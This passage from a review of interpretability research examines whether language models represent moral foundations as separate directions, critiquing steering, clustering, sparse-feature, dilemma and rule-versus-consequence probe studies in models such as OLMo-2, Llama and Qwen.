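The first row looks like good evidence that the binding foundations move together. Authority rose even more than loyalty, and the three foundations also correlate strongly (0.64 to 0.67) among 1,282 Norwegian respondents. Andersen and Dichas therefore conclude that the binding group is not separable at this layer.

The other rows undermine that conclusion. Steering towards the individualizing group raised the three binding scores even more overall, while steering towards the binding group lowered them. The loyalty vector also raised the loyalty score in both directions, although steering towards betrayal should have lowered it. In all four conditions, the five scores ended up closer together. They ranged from 22.1 to 34.7 before steering and from 26.9 to 30.6 after steering towards loyalty, which is an average answer of about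 5 out of 6 for each foundation. Care and fairness had started near the maximum, so they could hardly have risen.

Steering may therefore have made certain digits more likely instead of changing the model's moral emphasis. Reversing the answer scale would have tested this, but Andersen and Dichas did so only in their other experiments, not with activation steering. The flattening was nearly complete in two Qwen3 models, where steering towards loyalty left all five scores within 0.13 points of one another.

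The failure probably comes from the vectors and their strength, since a single pair of sentences can differ in many accidental ways. The questionnaire can detect selective changes. When Andersen and Dichas instead used prompts describing a person with individualizing or binding values, Gemma's scores for the two groups of values changed in opposite directions, by about 16 points each on average. However, the descriptions named several of the values, so the model only had to answer consistently with them.

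### Ablation and injection in OLMo-2 7B

Reblitz-Richardson reports the only results that directly compare on-target and off-target effects. In OLMo-2 7B, he removed each foundation's direction from the activations and measured the effect on continuations related to all six foundations, using 48 prompts. The on-target effect minus the off-target effect was −0.12 at layer 4 and −0.32 at layer 14, so removing a direction harmed its own foundation's continuations more than the others'. He then added each direction at increasing strengths:

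| Strength α | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-target minus off-target effect | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 1.85 | 3.59 |

If all six directions had the same effect, the differences would be zero. These figures are therefore evidence against a single axis, but they don't show how much steering one foundation moves the others. A difference of 3.59 could mean an on-target effect of 3.59 and no spillover, or an on-target effect of 13.59 and a spillover of 10. The selectivity could also come from subject matter, because a loyalty direction that only makes words about teams and nations more likely would still favour continuations about loyalty.

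Reblitz-Richardson calls these checks preliminary. The effects were largest at steering strengths that push activations well outside their normal range, and he did not compare the foundation directions with random ones. The other three steering studies report no such comparison.

Steering with random directions of the same length would show how large an effect any disturbance produces and how much selectivity arises by chance. If random directions also drew the scores together, that would suggest the flattening seen in Gemma is a general effect of disturbing the model. But random directions are a lenient control, because most lie where activations normally vary little and may barely change the model's output. Directions for non-moral concepts such as tense, built from matched sentences, would be stricter. Studies also need to check for effects outside morality, because Cho and colleagues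 found that reversing a general moral direction changed ratings of grammar and price.

Shuffling the foundation labels would isolate the shared component. A researcher would mix the moral sentences from all the foundations, divide them into random groups, and compute a direction for each group by comparing its sentences with their neutral partners. These directions would keep what all moral sentences share and lose most of what is specific to one foundation. If steering with them raised the care score as much as steering with the real care direction did, the care direction's effect on that score would come from the shared component.

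Stories in which foundations conflict would be another test. Hu and colleagues describe a son who kills the scammer who stole his elderly mother's savings, an act that is harmful but may be loyal. If the model has a single good–bad axis, steering towards virtue along either the loyalty or the care vector should shift its verdict on the son in the same direction. If it has separate axes, the loyalty vector should make the verdict more lenient and the care vector should make it harsher.

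## Moral structure the foundations do not capture

A researcher who computes a direction for care has already chosen care as a category. Linear probes can find a direction for almost any consistent difference between two sets of sentences, such as whether the wrongs they describe were committed at work or at home. Finding six foundation directions therefore doesn't show that a language model itself divides morality into those six categories. A division that emerges without supplied labels, or that carries over to new kinds of text, would be better evidence.

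### Clustering without labels

Reblitz-Richardson took the activations of OLMo-2 7B for moral sentences, set the foundation labels aside, and looked for groups with two standard methods. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Spectral clustering links similar points into a network and cuts it where the links are weakest. He tried two to eight clusters and kept the number with the best silhouette score. For a sentence at average distance a from its own cluster and b from the nearest other cluster, the score is

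s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

He then compared the clusters with the foundations using adjusted mutual information, which measures how much information a sentence's cluster gives about its foundation. A perfect match would score 1. The highest score at any layer was 0.032, and most layers were near zero or slightly below. If the method found only two clusters, the score could not have reached 1, but a clean split between the individualizing and binding foundations would have scored about 0.56 with the usual formula. The clusters therefore match neither the six foundations nor the theory's two groups.

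This is compatible with the near-perfect accuracy of the foundation probes, which only had to separate each foundation from neutral text. The clustering used only moral sentences, so it had to separate the foundations from one another.

Clustering also groups sentences by their largest differences, whereas a probe can use labels to find a small one. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for the setting, 0 at home and 5 at work, and another for the kind of wrong, 0 for cruelty and 1 for cheating. The squared distance between cruelty at home and cheating at home is 1, but between cruelty at home and cruelty at work it is 25. Two clusters would therefore divide the sentences by setting, with cruelty and cheating mixed in each. A probe trained to detect cheating would use only the second coordinate and make no mistakes.

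Reblitz-Richardson likewise concludes that the model encodes the foundations without organizing its moral activations around them. His results don't support his further claim that clustering recovers the shared moral component instead, because every sentence he clustered was moral, and a component common to them all could separate them only by degree. The clusters were also weak. With silhouette scores of 0.06 to 0.08, a typical sentence was only about 7% closer to its own cluster than to the next nearest one, so the clusters don't reveal a rival moral taxonomy either.

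His matched pairs would allow a fairer test. He could subtract each neutral sentence's activation from that of its moral partner, which would remove much of the effect of topic and grammar, and then cluster the differences. If the clusters still didn't match the foundations, the sentences' subject matter would be a less likely explanation.

### Sparse features near the foundation directions

Sparse autoencoders learn to rebuild each activation from a few active features. In the autoencoders that Yu and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only 64 of about 131,000 features are active for each token. Because training uses no moral labels or list of moral concepts, these features are better candidates than probe directions for the model's own units.

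Yu and colleagues used the foundations to decide which features to examine. They took the ten features closest to each foundation's direction at every fourth layer of four models. This search would have missed a feature for hypocrisy, for example, unless it lay near one of the five directions. GPT-5.1 then assigned a feature to a foundation only if the texts that activated it most, from a sample of 50,000 web documents, gave strong evidence for the assignment. Human reviewers checked these assignments and corrected about 8% of them.

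The features they list are distributed very unevenly:

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the foundations are made of smaller parts. Their main example is that care in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct splits into physical suffering and emotional distress. There is good evidence for the physical suffering part, since one feature responds to graphic accounts of atrocities and painful deaths. But their own table lists the feature they cite for emotional distress as an authority feature for organizational management. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct provides a clearer example, with one feature for condemnations of bullying and another for definitions of compassion.

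Many of the other features look more like topics than moral concerns. The reviewers accepted mentions of assistants' job titles as authority, low-calorie food as care, and the grading of medical evidence as fairness. Two feature numbers also appear at the same layers in the lists for both Llama models, but with different descriptions. This is very unlikely to happen by chance with separately trained autoencoders, so the lists may contain mistakes. An autoencoder with more features also tends to divide concepts more finely, so ten care features do not mean that the model has ten concepts of care.

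Yu and colleagues attribute the lack of loyalty features to their small sample of documents, not to a lack of loyalty in the models. Yet the same sample yielded 28 authority features. In the base Llama model, the loyalty and fairness directions also aligned better with individual features than the other foundations' directions did. Features near the loyalty direction therefore exist, but GPT-5.1 did not classify the passages that activate them as being about loyalty. The passages may concern armies or sports teams, which GPT-5.1 would have labeled neutral because it was instructed to be conservative. Alternatively, since loyalty and authority are hard to separate in these models, the features nearest to loyalty may be authority features. Counting how many of the ten features the two foundations share would test this.

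### Steering with ten features

To test whether these features affect behavior, Yu and colleagues added the ten directions for each foundation, scaled the sum to length 1, and steered along it. They compared this with steering along the whole foundation vector. Across four models and five foundations, steering with the ten features moved the matching questionnaire score more in 17 of 20 cases. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it shifted the loyalty and authority scores, which the whole vectors had barely moved.

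Ten features can together approximate the foundation vector even if no single one is close to it. If each has a cosine of c with the foundation vector and they are perpendicular to one another, their sum has a cosine of √10 × c with it, which is 0.47 for c = 0.15. But more than three-quarters of the sum's squared length is then perpendicular to the foundation vector, and the 17 cases suggest that this extra part often adds to the effect.

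Yu and colleagues think that the sparse features give access to moral signals that the whole vector averages out. Steering with these features might also disturb the model more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with the ten features lowered accuracy on a test of academic knowledge by up to 3.45 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the whole vector at the same strengths. The loss was at most 1.3 points in the other three models, so disturbance is a less likely explanation there. Steering towards care with the ten features for another foundation would show whether the choice of features matters.

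Steering changed the loyalty score even though none of the ten features had a recognizable connection with loyalty. A feature can evidently change answers to a questionnaire about loyalty without representing loyalty, so interpreting features by steering requires caution.

### Dilemmas between two foundations

A nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson used this conflict between care and authority as a model for 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the dilemmas and a matched neutral sentence for each. Reblitz-Richardson then trained a probe for each pair to distinguish the dilemmas from their neutral sentences.

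If the model builds its representation of a dilemma out of the foundations, the direction **w** for care–authority dilemmas should lie close to the plane that contains the care and authority directions. To measure how close, let **u**₁ and **u**₂ be the two foundation directions and c their cosine. Two perpendicular directions that span the same plane are

**e**₁ = **u**₁ and **e**₂ = (**u**₂ − c**u**₁) / √(1 − c²).

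The subspace membership score is the share of **w**'s squared length that lies in the plane:

S = (**w** · **e**₁)² + (**w** · **e**₂)².

A score of 1 means that **w** lies entirely in the plane, and 0 means that it is perpendicular to it.

At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, the care and authority directions have a cosine of 0.19. Suppose the direction for dilemmas like the nurse's has a cosine of 0.265 with each of them. Then **w** · **e**₁ is 0.265 and **w** · **e**₂ is 0.265 × (1 − 0.19) / √(1 − 0.19²), or 0.219. The sum of their squares, S, is 0.118.

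The cosine of 0.265 is invented, but 0.118 is the average score that Reblitz-Richardson reports over the 15 pairs, with each pair scored at its best layer. For planes spanned by two foundations that the dilemma does not involve, such as fairness and sanctity in the nurse's case, the average is 0.044. These planes are a fairer comparison than a random direction, which would score about 0.001, because all moral directions share a component. The difference remains when he averages over all layers instead of using the best one (0.091 against 0.039), and the other two OLMo models show a similar ratio.

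Two dilemmas that share a foundation also have more similar directions. At layer 13, the mean cosine is 0.273 for such pairs and 0.196 for pairs that share none.

These results are some of the best evidence that the foundation labels correspond to something consistent in the model. The care-specific part of the care direction carries over from short statements to dilemmas, where care is only one of two concerns. But the same language model wrote both the statements and the dilemmas, and it may have used similar words for care in each.

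The overlap is also small. The same formula gives 0.145 for the loyalty direction in the care–authority plane at layer 7. An average dilemma is therefore no closer to the plane of its own two foundations than loyalty is to the plane of care and authority.

### Tension, narrative style or noise

On average, about 88% of a dilemma direction's squared length lies outside the plane of its two foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder encodes features of the conflict, and concludes that the model represents moral tension rather than a verdict. As evidence, he notes that for 14 of the 15 pairs, the two foundations contribute almost equally to the part inside the plane. If the direction already encoded a verdict for the nurse, he argues, care should dominate.

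However, two foundations can contribute equally without conflicting. A case where a nurse eases a patient's pain by following protocol involves both care and authority. The probes contrast dilemmas with neutral text, so they mainly measure which concerns are relevant, and both concerns can remain relevant after the model has reached a verdict.

Another of his analyses points to narrative style. When he clustered all 21 directions, the six foundations formed one group and the 15 dilemmas another. When he kept only the part of each direction that lies in the space of the foundation directions, the two groups disappeared. Sanctity, for instance, joined the fairness–sanctity and care–sanctity dilemmas. He attributes the original separation to the difference between plain statements and narratives. But that separation came from the part of the dilemma directions outside the foundation space, and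 elsewhere in the paper he attributes that part to tension.

Narrative style is the simpler explanation, but much of it should cancel out if each dilemma's matched neutral partner is also a narrative. Some of the style probably remains, because a dilemma needs a justification, introduced by words such as "because" or "even though", and a neutral sentence doesn't.

The cosines between dilemmas limit how much either explanation can account for. If a single tension component, or a single style component, made up 80% of every dilemma direction's squared length, any two dilemmas would have a cosine of about 0.8. Dilemmas with no foundation in common have a mean cosine of 0.196, so everything that all dilemmas share, including general moral relevance, accounts for about a fifth of each measured direction's squared length. The six foundation directions have a slightly higher mean cosine at the same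 layer, 0.23, so there is no sign that dilemmas share anything beyond what the foundations share.

Much of the remainder may be sampling error. Each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs, and Reblitz-Richardson lowered his stability threshold for these directions from 0.8 to 0.7. If a direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the one that unlimited text would give, about half of its squared length is error (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Topics specific to the 20 stories could account for more of the remainder. The low cosines rule out only a large component common to all dilemmas, so the model might still represent each kind of conflict, such as care against authority, as a separate concept.

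Rewriting the stories so that the two foundations agree would test the tension account. In the nurse's case, for example, the protocol would require the painkiller. The rewritten stories should score much lower along the remainder if it encodes tension, but their scores should hardly change if it encodes style or topic.

### Rule-based and consequence-based questions

Moral structure can also cut across the foundations. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) studies whether models distinguish questions that appeal to a rule from questions that appeal to consequences. Each prompt describes an action from an existing benchmark and asks whether it is acceptable, given either a stated social rule or the effects on those involved. The 720 training prompts are divided equally among the four combinations of reasoning style (rule or consequence) and correct verdict (permissive or prohibitive).

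Shi trained one probe for style and another for polarity at each layer of three instruction-tuned models. The table gives the correlations at the layer where the two probes differed most clearly.

| Model | Layer | Style scores with actual style | Style scores with actual polarity | Polarity scores with actual polarity | Style scores with polarity scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 of 28 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
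| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.91 | −0.02 |

Shi concludes that the models have two perpendicular directions instead of a single axis of strictness. This would partly support both monists and pluralists. The polarity axis would be a single scale of acceptability for both kinds of question, as monists expect, while the style axis would represent which consideration is at issue, separately from the verdict, as pluralists expect. Style divides morality differently from the foundations, though, because people can condemn cruelty, cheating or betrayal either for breaking a rule or for its effects.

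The near-zero correlations between the two sets of scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the design makes style and polarity independent. In Qwen, the scores correlate so strongly with these labels that they could not correlate with each other above about 0.27, whatever the angle between the directions.

A common polarity axis is also less certain than it seems, because Shi trained the polarity probe on questions about rules and questions about consequences together. If a model had a separate verdict direction for each, the probe could combine them and succeed on both. Training the probe only on questions about rules and testing it on questions about consequences would test whether the two share an axis.

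The polarity probe may measure something other than a verdict. It classified every held-out benchmark prompt correctly, while Qwen's answers were correct only 61.3% of the time. Qwen may represent the correct verdict without giving it, or the probe may rely on some other cue. Shi acknowledges that the four combinations are not balanced within each source benchmark, so some of the probe's accuracy could come from cues to which benchmark a prompt came from.

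The evidence that the style axis represents reasoning is even weaker. On 32 new prompts that Shi wrote by hand, the style probe got 19 right (59.4%), and guessing would do at least as well about 19% of the time. A simple keyword search scored 75%. When Shi held out each benchmark in turn, accuracy was at least 90% on three but only 51.7% on the fourth, in which both kinds of question begin with the same words. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how a question is framed, not that they have internalized two styles of moral reasoning.

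Steering showed that the style direction affects answers. In Qwen, it shifted the balance between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" more than twice as much as two random directions did. The studies of steering along foundations did not include such a comparison. But pushing one way along the style direction made "acceptable" more likely in all four combinations, so style and polarity may be nearly independent when a probe reads them but still interact when the model answers. Shi suggests that the model learned in training to associate rules with permission, but elsewhere the paper describes the same push as a push towards consequences.

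Shi also steered the model on ten scenarios in which the rule and the consequences support opposite verdicts. Correct answers about rules rose from four to seven out of ten, while those about consequences stayed at eight. Shi argues that a general bias towards "acceptable" would have changed both. But the model's preference shifted similarly on both kinds of question, and Shi also suggests that the model was too confident in its answers about consequences for steering to flip them. If so, a general bias would produce the same result.

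### Disagreement between ethical theories

Deontology and utilitarianism are the philosophical counterparts of Shi's two styles. Besides testing how well probes for different theories transfer, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly a deontology probe and a utilitarian probe disagree about the same scenario. If the probes give probabilities p₁ and p₂, the conflict score is

C = |p₁ − p₂| × min(2|p₁ − 0.5|, 2|p₂ − 0.5|).

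The second factor is the confidence of the less certain probe. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.64, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.04.

The researchers then had each model answer scenarios with high and low conflict scores ten times each. Answers varied more when the conflict was high, and the correlation between conflict and variation was 0.36 in Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B. Competing moral representations might make the answers unstable, but Xu and colleagues caution that a difficult or ambiguous scenario could produce both the conflict and the varying answers.

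The utilitarian and deontology probes could use the same good–bad axis and still disagree about acts that fall between their thresholds. But these disagreements would all run the same way, because the stricter probe would never accept an act that the more lenient one rejects. A single axis could not explain disagreements in both directions, for example if only the utilitarian probe accepted a kind lie and only the deontology probe accepted a truthful answer that gets someone killed. The conflict score uses the absolute difference between the probes' probabilities, so it discards the direction of each disagreement, which is needed to tell these cases apart.
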